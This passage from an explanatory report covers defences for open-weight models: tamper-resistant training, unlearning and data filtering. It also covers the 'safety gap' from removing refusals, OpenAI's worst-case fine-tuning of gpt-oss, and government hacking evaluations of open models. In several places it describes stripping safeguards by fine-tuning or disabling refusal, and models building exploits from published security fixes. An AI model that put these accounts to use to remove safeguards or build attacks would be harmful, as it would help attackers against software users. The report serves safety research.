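Here attack(θ) means the weights after a simulated attack. L_TR is a penalty that is high if the attacked model does well on dangerous material, and E averages it over the simulated attacks. L_retain penalizes the loss of other abilities. It adds the model's prediction error on harmless text to a measure of how much TAR has changed the model's internal activity. The two λs weight the penalties, and for biology they were 4 for L_TR and 1 for L_retain. The aim is a model that still does badly on dangerous material after an attack and otherwise changes as little as possible.

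Calculating exactly how each weight affects the result of a 64-step attack would take too much computing, so TAR uses an approximation. It finds the adjustment that would make the attacked copy safer and applies it to the original model.

The choice of penalty mattered a lot. When the model was rewarded for raising the attacker's prediction error, it learned to make the error spike in the first few steps of an attack, after which the attacker quickly recovered. Tamirisa and colleagues got better results by rewarding the attacked copy for being as uncertain as possible about the next word. With this penalty, the defence eventually held through the whole simulated attack.

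They tested TAR on a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights, using WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions. The questions cover expert knowledge close to dangerous knowledge in biology, chemistry and hacking, but the answers aren't hazardous. Random guessing gets 25% right. The table shows scores before and after up to 26 kinds of fine-tuning attack, most of them 500 steps long.

| Subject | Undefended model | TAR before attacks | TAR after attacks | Best other method after attacks | General knowledge, undefended | General knowledge with TAR |
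|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 61.3% | 67.3% | 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 44.3% | 68.2% | 56.5% |
| Hacking | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 41.3% | 68.2% | 60.7% |

With TAR, the model stayed close to guessing in chemistry and hacking and regained only a little knowledge of biology, whereas the other methods lost most of their effect. But TAR also lowered the model's general knowledge scores by an average of 10.6 points. In the biology case, the model lost about 30% of its margin over guessing on subjects unrelated to weapons. A company competing for users would be reluctant to release a model with that much damage.

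TAR was less effective at preserving refusals. After fine-tuning attacks, harmful requests succeeded 63.9% of the time with TAR, compared with 72.5% for the same model with ordinary refusal training. TAR also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

### What independent tests found

Using TAR to suppress knowledge is a form of unlearning, the attempt to remove knowledge a model has already acquired. Another well-known form, circuit breaking, trains the model so that dangerous text produces scrambled internal activity while harmless text produces the same activity as before.

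Unlearning often seems to hide knowledge instead of removing it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used circuit breaking to suppress a model's knowledge of dangerous biology, then fine-tuned the model on Wikipedia text unrelated to biology. The knowledge soon came back. The new text couldn't have taught it, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

Casper and colleagues compared the claims in papers on tamper resistance with the results other researchers got when they attacked the same kinds of defence. The papers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning examples. In outside tests, the best defences lasted only several hundred fine-tuning steps, and the leading methods of safety fine-tuning and unlearning consistently failed within dozens of steps.

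The gap is smaller than it looks from these numbers, because each training step usually processes several examples. With 16 examples per step, a defence that lasts 300 steps has withstood 4,800 examples. However, the defences that lasted longest in outside tests also tended to badly damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their comparison because it was delicate and needed a lot of computing power, and because two earlier studies had found that it struggled to resist fine-tuning and made the model less fluent. In TamperBench, models with added defences did little better than those without.

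One reason for the difference is that the people who design a defence have to decide which attacks to test. Tamirisa and colleagues added new attacks to their tests whenever they found one that broke an early version of TAR, and showed that they could patch particular weaknesses. But an attacker chooses a method after the release, when it is too late for a patch. Casper and colleagues and *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* both report that defences built against one kind of tampering have failed against others.

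Even a defence that withstood thousands of steps of fine-tuning might not stop many people. Casper and colleagues point out that an attack of that length may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Anyone who can run a hundred steps already has the hardware, software and skill to run several thousand.

### Filtering the training data

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether filtering training data could keep knowledge related to biological weapons out of a model. They trained several models from scratch, identical except for the data. Each had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words).

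Their filter works in two stages. In the first, a program searches each document for terms on a blocklist that another language model compiled from about 24,000 papers on relevant biology. A document with fewer than two of these terms goes straight into the training data. This stage takes very little compute and cleared about 91% of documents.

In the second stage, a small language model estimates how likely each remaining document is to contain the unwanted material. It can distinguish a paper on how a virus spreads between mammals from a news story that only mentions pathogens. The filter removes documents that score above a threshold.

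The second stage used 0.83% as much computing as training the model. The whole filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 GPUs, or 2,880 GPU hours, which would cost a little under $6,000 at $2 per GPU hour. The percentage should be lower for a larger model trained on the same text, because the computing needed for filtering depends on the amount of text, not the size of the model.

For the most heavily filtered model, which researchers have since used in other tests, O'Brien and colleagues skipped the second filtering stage and removed every document the blocklist caught. This removed 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.4% in a shorter final phase. They preferred losing harmless documents to letting dangerous ones through. For a milder version, they used both stages in the final phase and removed about 5% of the documents there.

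A developer who gets the filter wrong may not find out until training is over, and may then have to train the model again. Casper and colleagues also note that filters must handle text in many languages, and that larger models may need stricter filtering if they can learn more from each document the filter misses. Several leading companies have said they filter their training data, but when O'Brien and colleagues wrote, none had published precise details of what they removed or how well it worked.

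### How the filtered models held up

O'Brien and colleagues used the biology questions from WMDP, but found that a model could do well on them without any knowledge of biology. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% right. They therefore dropped questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, leaving 868. They also made a version in which the model evaluates each answer without being shown the others.

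On that second version, the filtered models did no better than chance. They scored about the same as the unfiltered model on general knowledge, common sense and reading. However, the general knowledge test left out virology and medical genetics because they overlap with what the filter removes, and a vaccine researcher would probably find the filtered models weaker in those subjects.

The filtered models also resisted tampering, withstanding over ten times as much fine-tuning as the best earlier defences. They still showed substantial resistance after O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them on papers about the missing subjects for as many as 10,000 steps, covering about 300 million tokens. Harmless fine-tuning, which had quickly undone circuit breaking, didn't bring back any dangerous knowledge.

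The filtered models did worse in one test, in which researchers interfered with a model's internal activity while it answered multiple-choice questions. The same interference failed when the model had to judge each answer separately, so O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it mainly brought out general tricks for multiple-choice tests. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it more resistant to this interference.

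Ten thousand steps is still not much. The attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs, which costs $68 at $2 per GPU hour. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge this, but think getting good data would be harder for an attacker. The WMDP questions and the accompanying papers cost more than $200,000 to put together, although they are fairly harmless. A collection of truly dangerous material would need more expertise and might be harder to obtain.

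This is a reasonable argument, but nobody knows how much data an attacker would need. As with removing refusals, only one group would have to do the retraining, since it could then publish the model. Filtering therefore protects much more against individuals and small groups than against a state or a well-funded organisation.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried to go beyond filtering by teaching models false information about dangerous biology. They had another model rewrite the papers with errors, then mixed the altered papers into the training data. This had no clear benefit and often raised the filtered models' scores. The false papers may have made the models familiar enough with the vocabulary to guess better.

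Filtering doesn't work for every kind of harm. Two other groups removed toxic and otherwise harmful text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to jailbreak. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because being rude or going along with a bad request takes no special knowledge. A model can pick up such behaviour from almost any text, whereas the details of a laboratory technique appear in relatively few documents. If they are right, filtering is well suited to preventing misuse for biological weapons but not for harassment or fraud.

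Filtering is not guaranteed to work in biology either. Casper and colleagues report that it was ineffective in gpt-oss, according to OpenAI's worst-case tests. They also report that removing a narrow scientific topic has worked less well than removing a whole field. The models in *Deep Ignorance* were small and weak by current standards, and a stronger model might infer some of the missing knowledge from related science that the filter let through.

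### When the dangerous text is in the prompt

A model can use information it didn't learn in training if the user supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when they were given the abstract. This matters because many AI systems can now search the web and read what they find.

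Circuit breaking made models worse at using dangerous text, even when the answer was in the prompt, but it stopped working after fine-tuning. None of the defences, alone or combined, worked when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and put the dangerous text in its prompt.

How serious this is depends on what the model adds to the paper. O'Brien and colleagues think the uplift would be limited if a user can find the right paper, since they could also read it themselves. But a paper can be easy to find and hard to understand, and a model that explains it and corrects mistakes may help a novice a good deal. However, a filtered model may be bad at choosing what to search for. Human experts search better than novices, and Casper and colleagues think the same is probably true of models, though they know of no direct test on large ones.

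The same property could be useful in a closed model. Its developer could filter dangerous biology out of the training data and keep it in a separate database, which the model could consult only when working for vetted scientists. A developer that publishes weights can't do this, because it doesn't control what users put in the prompt.

### The October 2026 challenge

In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) argue that a model can be slow to relearn something for reasons other than missing knowledge. Their argument relies on the fact that two models can give exactly the same answers and still learn at different speeds.

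A tiny model could multiply its input by two weights, a and b. If both weights are 1, the output equals the input. If a is 10 and b is 0.1, the output is the same, so no user could tell the difference. But training adjusts the two weights separately, and the effect of a small step on their product is proportional to a² + b². That sum is 2 when both weights are 1 and about 100 when they are 10 and 0.1, so the same step changes the output about fifty times as much in the second case.

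Large language models also contain groups of weights that someone can rescale against each other without changing the model's answers. Rosati and colleagues did this to the unfiltered and most heavily filtered models from *Deep Ignorance*. They then fine-tuned each model on 1,173 of the WMDP biology questions and held out another 100 for testing. Each condition had three runs of 293 steps. The table shows how many steps a typical run took to reach 60% accuracy on the training questions, along with the final scores.

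| Model | Median updates to reach 60% | Final score on training questions | Final score on unseen questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as released | 125 | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered, as released | 150 | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 125 | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 225 | 61.5% | 42.7% |

As released, the filtered model took 25 updates longer than the unfiltered one. Rescaling the filtered model removed this delay. Rescaling the unfiltered model in the opposite direction made it take 225 updates, more than the filtered model took as released, although nobody had removed biology from its training data.

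Rosati and colleagues conclude that the resistance reported in *Deep Ignorance* is an artefact of how the weights are scaled, and that filtering may do little or nothing against tampering. Their experiment is too small to support that. It ran for 293 updates with four questions each, whereas O'Brien and colleagues ran 10,000 steps with far more text in each. Rosati and colleagues also checked accuracy only every 25 updates, so the original delay of 25 updates was the shortest they could detect. Filtering made so little difference in their test to begin with that the result can't account for resistance that lasted thousands of steps.

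Another problem is that Rosati and colleagues used the full question set, including questions that a model can answer by picking the longest option. Fine-tuning on such questions could raise a filtered model's score to about 46% without teaching it any biology. On the unseen questions, the rescaled filtered model also scored six points lower than the unfiltered one. With only 100 questions, that difference could easily be due to chance, but filtering may have had some effect.

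Slowing down an unfiltered model is also no substitute for filtering it. The rescaled model gives the same answers as before, so anyone who gets past its refusals can still ask it about dangerous biology. An attacker could also reverse the rescaling in a single pass through the weights, without any training.

Rosati and colleagues are more convincing about what developers can promise. They prove that removing information can't by itself guarantee slow relearning. In their simplest example, the right answer always equals the input, which is either 1 or −1, and the model multiplies the input by a single weight a. If a is 0, the model always outputs 0, which contains no information about the answer. Its error is ½(a − 1)², so one training step of size 1 moves a from 0 to 1, and the model is then always right.

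Rescaling had a similar effect after unlearning. A very small language model that had unlearned how to tell two kinds of news story apart needed 280 steps to relearn the task, but only 25 after rescaling. Although this was a single run on an easy task, it suggests that a step count is weak evidence of a defence's strength unless the tester has also tried the version of the model that relearns fastest, among those an attacker could make with little effort.

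Rosati and colleagues accept that filtering and unlearning can still be useful, and say that their result limits only what developers can certify. Rescaling the filtered model and then repeating the full 10,000-step attack, using questions that a model can't answer by guessing, would settle the dispute. Until someone does that, the evidence favours filtering over the alternatives, but a developer shouldn't treat 10,000 steps as a guaranteed minimum.

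### Filtering hacking skills out of Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI has tried a form of data filtering on Kimi K3.1 Pro, one of the strongest open-weight models. The company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of Kimi K3 with much more training. During that extra training, Moonshot noticed the model steadily getting better at exploiting software flaws, although nobody had set out to teach it to hack. According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in its general training data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for completing tasks). It removed both before the open release and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

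Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without these cuts. In the test, a model receives a program's source code, a short hint and the finished program, and has three attempts to build a working attack. The test uses real, recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The version without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released model 81%. Kimi K3 had solved 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

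The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but removed only about a sixth of its gains since Kimi K3. The rest apparently came from getting better at programming and at long tasks in general, which Moonshot did not want to prevent.

The experiment is only a partial test of filtering, because Moonshot cut material only from the later stages of training. K3.1 Pro started from the weights of Kimi K3, which could already solve a third of the tasks. *Deep Ignorance*, by contrast, filtered the training data from the beginning. The scores also apply only to the model as released. Someone with suitable data could try to train the missing skills back in, starting from a model that already solves four out of five tasks.

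Even a filter applied from the start would face a harder problem in hacking than in biology. Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether filtering can limit abilities that are closely tied to useful ones, and give attack and defence in computer security as their example. A programmer fixing a flaw and a criminal exploiting it both have to understand how it works. Much of what they need to know, such as how a program uses memory, is also part of ordinary programming. No blocklist could therefore separate hacking from programming the way one can separate most biology papers from the rest of the internet.

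Moonshot's test also resembles the case in which filtering failed in biology, when the user supplied the missing information in the prompt. The model gets the source code and a hint, so it needs no prior knowledge of the flaw. It mainly has to reason about code, whereas filtering has worked best at removing factual knowledge. An attacker who targets open-source software can supply the code just as easily.

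According to Maier, Moonshot defends the release by saying that it doesn't want its open weights to advance AI's hacking abilities and that K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. It adds that open access helps defenders, such as those who check old code that rarely gets a security review. Outsiders can't check this argument about marginal risk against Moonshot's internal test. Like OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with o3, it also leaves out the closed models' deployment safeguards.

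The cuts may not deny attackers much. By Moonshot's count, DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test, so someone who finds K3.1 Pro too weak can download that instead. Deeper cuts would do more, but they would also hurt people who use open models for security work, as Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 after it was breached. To bring K3.1 Pro back down to Kimi K3's 33%, Moonshot would probably have had to give up much of the programming progress that was its reason for releasing a new model.

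## What can a released model do without safeguards, and how far behind the closed frontier is it?

Even after Moonshot cut hacking material from its later training, Kimi K3.1 Pro could build a working attack in about four out of five tests. Once someone has removed a model's refusals, the harm it can do depends mainly on how capable it is. Tests of the model as released can miss this capability, because a model that refuses gets the same low score as one that doesn't know the answer.

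### Knowledge multiplied by willingness

A model that knows a lot about dangerous pathogens but won't discuss them is of little use to an attacker, and so is one that answers every question wrongly. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, combine knowledge and willingness in one measure:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

Accuracy is the share of questions the model answers correctly on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge closely related to dangerous knowledge. Compliance is the share of openly harmful requests the model goes along with. The safety gap is the result for a copy with its safeguards removed minus the result for the model as released.

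Suppose a model gets 70% of the questions right and complies with 10% of harmful requests. Its effective dangerous capability is 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07. If someone removes its refusals and it then complies with 95% of harmful requests, the figure rises to 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.665. The safety gap is the difference, 0.595. By this measure the model is 9.5 times as dangerous, although its accuracy has not changed.

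Dombrowski and colleagues applied the measure to Llama 3 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion weights, and to smaller Qwen models. To measure compliance, they had another model write 1,111 questions about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks. They removed refusals from most of the models in two ways, by fine-tuning on 51 harmful examples and by disabling the part of the model that controls refusal.

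Accuracy on biology questions rose with model size, from about 55% for the smallest Llama model to about 85% for the largest, and removing the refusals hardly changed it. Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests, while copies with the refusals removed complied with up to 95%. At 95% compliance, effective dangerous capability (accuracy multiplied by compliance) would be 0.52 for the smallest model and 0.81 for the largest. With refusals intact, nearly all the models scored below 0.05. A developer who tested only the intact versions would see little difference between a small model and a larger one that could do much more harm without its refusals.

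The scores for small models are less alarming than they look. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer gets 46% of the WMDP biology questions right, so a model that did only this and complied 95% of the time would score 0.44. The smallest Llama model scores 0.09 above that level and the largest 0.37 above. Danger probably grows faster with model size than the raw scores do.

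The multiplication also assumes that a model answers dangerous requests as accurately as it answers the harmless test questions. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that their measure is too high if the model is less accurate on dangerous requests. They know of no test that pairs realistic dangerous requests with correct answers, and publishing one could help attackers.

A dangerous model can also have a small safety gap. If a model never refuses requests, removing its safeguards changes nothing, so its gap is zero.

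### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

An attacker can remove a released model's refusals and also train it to be better at causing harm. In August 2025, before publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous such training could make the model. It assumed an attacker with technical skill, suitable data and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. That budget is hundreds of times what Anthropic later spent on removing the refusals from GLM-5.3.

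OpenAI first trained gpt-oss to comply with harmful requests. The model then refused almost none of them and could still do as well on general tests as before. For the biology tests, OpenAI also trained it to solve biology problems and search the web. For the hacking tests, OpenAI trained it on puzzles that require breaking into a system and retrieving a hidden piece of text.

OpenAI compared the retrained gpt-oss with its own closed model, o3, and with three open-weight models: DeepSeek's R1, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3. The table shows how the retrained model did in biology.

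| Biology test | Compared with o3 | Compared with other open models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical know-how that experts rarely write down | One point better | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| Questions about laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than R1 |
| Long written answers, which gpt-oss mostly refused before retraining | Worse | No clear difference |
| Solving problems in experiments | Worse | Clearly better |
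| Average of four tests by the non-profit SecureBio | About the same | 3 to 5 points better than R1 with web search |

As released, gpt-oss scored zero on the long written answers because it refused to give them. After retraining, it did better than human experts on that test. It was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even though OpenAI had created training data for that skill. The retrained model did worse than o3 at hacking.

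Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI asked whether an attacker could raise the model to the company's "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. An internal safety group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach "High" in biology or hacking, even after the extra training. OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology. Another open model already scored about as well on most tests, so the company concluded that the release would add little risk and went ahead.

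OpenAI gave gpt-oss extra training but gave none to the other open models it was compared with. An attacker could have improved those models too, so the comparison probably overstated how much gpt-oss added.

The comparison with o3 was more lenient because OpenAI used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse, whereas a real attacker would have to get past the public version's safeguards. OpenAI was also evaluating its own product.

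The study's method is still a good model for other developers because it tested what an attacker could do with the weights. Its conclusion applies only to gpt-oss and to the alternatives available in August 2025. OpenAI was already treating a newer closed product, ChatGPT Agent, as "High" in biology, so open-weight models were likely to reach that level before long.

### Small steps that add up

OpenAI's question about other open models is a test of marginal risk. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues made the general case for such tests in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They argued that showing an open model can help with something harmful isn't enough, since a search engine may help just as much. They said analysts should also ask how much of the risk already existed, what defences are in place, what evidence shows that open models add to the risk, and how easily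 new defences could address the added risk. They found that most research at the time did not answer these questions.

This is a sensible standard for a single release, since withholding a model that adds little risk still denies people its benefits.

Each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, so risk can grow substantially even if every developer could truthfully say that its own model made little difference. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of success, and each new release raises that chance by a tenth of its current value. The first release adds only a tenth of a percentage point, but the chance is 2.6% after ten releases and nearly 11% after twenty-five.

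Something like this may be happening with hacking. Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash scored about the same on Moonshot's test, so each developer can point to the other's model as evidence that its own adds little. But both scored more than twice as high as Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July.

Comparisons with closed models have a similar weakness. Open models nearly always trail the best closed ones, so a developer that asks only whether its model surpasses them will rarely find a reason to withhold it.

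A fixed limit avoids both problems because it doesn't move when somebody else releases a model. OpenAI's "High" level is one example, although the company chose it and can change it. But if one developer ignores a fixed limit, the others gain little safety by holding back. Marginal risk is therefore more useful for judging what one company's restraint would achieve at a given moment, while a rule that binds every developer is better based on a fixed limit.

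### How well open models can hack

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested the hacking abilities of AI models since 2023. In July 2026 it published its first estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones in this area, in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

One evaluation used 70 separate tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a code. The easiest were meant for technically trained people with little knowledge of security, and the hardest usually require an expert with more than ten years' experience. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well at every difficulty level as the best closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched a closed model from five months earlier.

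AISI also tested whether models could carry out a long attack on their own. It built The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines in which an attacker has to complete 32 steps in order. AISI estimates this would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released a little under seven months earlier.

AISI used the two kinds of test to estimate a lag of four to seven months behind the closed frontier. It had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. It places less weight on the simulated networks because it has fewer of them. Also, a model that gets stuck in one may have the hacking skill for the next step but be unable to follow a long plan.

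Refusals barely affected the results. V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, and the testers simply asked again.

The open models were also cheaper to run. AISI calculated these costs from the developers' advertised prices.

| Model | One long attempt on a simulated network | Average cost of a task the compared pair always solved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About $85 | $15.17 |
| GLM-5.2 | About $46 | $6.12 |
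| Claude Opus 4.5 | About $85 | $12.50 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 | $0.28 |

For the price of one attempt with Opus 4.5, an attacker could make 71 attempts with V4-Pro. The extra attempts help if failure is partly luck, but not if the model lacks a skill the attack requires. V4-Pro got less far than GLM-5.2 on the simulated network, so the cheapest model was not the best choice for a long attack.

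AISI and its American counterpart CAISI tested Kimi K3 together in July, shortly before Moonshot was due to publish the weights. In their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 performed much better than GLM-5.2 but much worse than the best closed models. It completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps on The Last Ones, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models.

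Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models had done so in six or seven out of ten. If one in ten is Kimi K3's true rate and attempts are independent, an attacker who made 22 attempts would have a 90% chance of at least one success. But ten attempts are too few to measure the rate precisely. The network also had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. In a real company, alarms from a few failed attempts might alert somebody before one succeeded.

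The gap was wider when the testers asked for exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw. They used 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome. Models received credit for progress towards a full exploit. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. But Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, in which the attacker can run any code they like on the target. The best closed models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. An average score can therefore make a model look closer to the frontier than it is for the most serious attacks.

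For these comparisons, the testers switched off the usual filters on the closed American models, so the results show more capability than a member of the public could easily get from those models. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

Z.ai's GLM-5.3 followed in August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported the company's own scores. On a test of finding known flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5%, ahead of two leading closed models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On the V8 test also used on Kimi K3, it came third among the models Z.ai tried, behind those two.

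An independent experiment gives a better idea of what such scores mean in practice. When programmers fix a flaw in open-source software, the corrected code is often public before users receive the update. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026, *AI can turn security fixes into working exploits*) gave GLM-5.3 Firefox security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. The model worked out the flaw from the fix and built an attack that needed only one click from the victim, and it did this for six versions of the browser. Each attack cost roughly $1,000. Firefox has more than 200 million users (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

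The experiment was controlled, and the fixes showed the model where to look. Even so, it suggests that a flaw can remain dangerous after it has been fixed. When a project publishes its code, the fix itself may reveal the flaw to attackers.

### Why the estimates differ

The published estimates of the capability lag range from about two months to seven. They measure different things, and most of them are compatible.

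Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, found in October that GLM-5.3, the best open model on Epoch AI's hacking index, matched the scores the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. For general ability, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months, which amounts to eight points on its main index, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

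Raschka measures the lag as the number of days between the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as well as an open model and the day the open model's weights became public. By this method, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. By December 3 it was 93 days behind, because Raschka was now counting from a later date and no better open model had appeared.

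| Source | Ability | Open model | Comparable closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Separate hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Long simulated attacks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | General | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | Best closed models on the index | 6 to 7 months |
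| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Average of the best since January | Best closed models on the index | 4 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Fable 5.1 | 64 days at release, 93 days on December 3 |

The measured gap depends heavily on which closed models are included. Raschka includes only publicly available models, which leaves out Anthropic's restricted Mythos models. He also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. His figure is a good estimate of how long a customer who insists on open weights has to wait, but it understates how far open models are behind the best closed ones.

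The gap also varies by type of ability, though not in a consistent direction. CAISI found GLM-5.2 closer to the frontier in hacking than in general ability, while Epoch AI's figures suggest the opposite for open models overall. The tests differ, and a company can also train a model to be especially good in one of these areas.

The estimates also show no clear trend. AISI found a shorter lag in hacking than it had in 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag in general ability of about three months in October 2025, slightly shorter than the current four. Raschka's figures for individual models go up and down: 71 days for the largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek's R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo.

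None of this measures the lag in biology, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its hacking tests. The SecureBio results for gpt-oss are one older data point. The retrained model did about as well as o3, which had come out a little under four months earlier, but it did worse than o3 on most of OpenAI's own tests.

### Has an open model caught up with Mythos Preview?

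The lag is a rough measure of how much time a head start like Project Glasswing gives defenders. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, so with a lag of four to seven months, an open-weight model would match it between August and November.

The first open model that might have met this deadline was GLM-5.3, released in August. In September, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic wrote that models with abilities like those of Mythos Preview "have now arrived", because GLM-5.3 could also build complete exploits without human help. Lee and Barry's index suggests that GLM-5.3 was less capable than this. A lag of six to seven months would put it level with the closed models of January or February, before Mythos Preview appeared. Both accounts could be right, since GLM-5.3 could have the same kind of ability as Mythos Preview without being as good at it.

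The evidence for Kimi K3.1 Pro is stronger and comes from a government tester. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on December 8, reports results on three new simulated networks that are better secured than the earlier ones. Anthropic released Mythos 5, a later model than Mythos Preview, in June. Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro in October and published the weights in November, so it caught up in four to five months.

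*Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro completed the whole attack on a small network called Doing Life in three of ten attempts, and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, K3.1 Pro succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. Differences this small could easily be chance, so the results support a tie rather than a win for K3.1 Pro. Each successful attack with K3.1 Pro cost about $42.

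K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks, and AISI did not have to jailbreak or alter it. Its safety gap for attacks of this kind is close to zero because there were no effective refusals to remove. Moonshot had filtered out hacking material, but the model still matched Mythos 5.

An open-weight model has therefore very probably matched Mythos Preview at attacking simulated networks, and did so within the period AISI's estimate implied. It is less clear whether an open-weight model has matched it at discovering unknown flaws, the ability that most worried Anthropic. AISI's networks contain exploitable weaknesses, Ament and colleagues supplied the fixes, and the V8 test starts from a known flaw. Doing well on these tests doesn't prove that a model could find flaws that experts had long missed, as Mythos Preview did.

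### What defenders can do with the time

A few months is short compared with the time patching takes. Two days before K3.1 Pro's weights came out, Anthropic still knew of patches for only about one in eight of the open-source flaws it had reported. The Firefox experiment suggests that even those patches could help attackers for a while. Software projects could reduce this danger by releasing updates as soon as they publish a fix.

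The lag helps organisations without access to the closed model only if their suppliers use the time to fix the software they depend on, or if the organisations themselves take the warning as a reason to improve ordinary precautions.

Open models can become more dangerous even if their lag behind closed models stays the same. AISI thinks the gap has broadly held since July, but that open models have become considerably better at hacking because the closed models they follow have improved. A four-month lag behind a model that can barely finish a simulated attack is much less worrying than the same lag behind one that finishes most of them.

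Closed models have already made the next such step. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both got through Zero Energy, AISI's hardest network, which neither K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 could. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, so a lag of four to seven months would put an open-weight equivalent between mid-March and mid-June 2027. Martin reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also expects open-weight models to reach today's closed frontier in 2027. The March-to-June estimate assumes that past lags will continue, and a large jump may take longer to copy than a small one. But AISI gave a similar warning about Mythos Preview in July, and Moonshot had caught up with its successor by the autumn.

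Attackers without data-centre hardware would have to wait longer. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best AI systems from a year or less earlier. If that lag still holds, the abilities Anthropic restricted in April 2026 could be available on home computers by about April 2027.

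## Have released models been misused, and would anyone know?

Tests can measure what a model can do once its safeguards are removed, but not whether anyone has used such a model to cause harm. People have certainly done so with image models, mainly to make sexual images of children. There is much less evidence of other crimes, partly because someone who runs a model at home leaves few records.

### Sexual images of children

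The best evidence comes from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse imagery online and works to remove it. UK law allows its analysts to view and assess this material. The IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) reports that in 2025 they judged 8,029 AI-generated images and videos to show realistic child sexual abuse. That was 14% more than in 2024, according to the IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026).

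The number of videos grew far more, from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025. If the overall total includes all of these videos, still images fell from roughly 7,000 to 4,600, so much of the change was a shift from images to video. Analysts put 65% of the AI videos in the most extreme legal category, compared with 43% of the criminal videos that did not involve AI.

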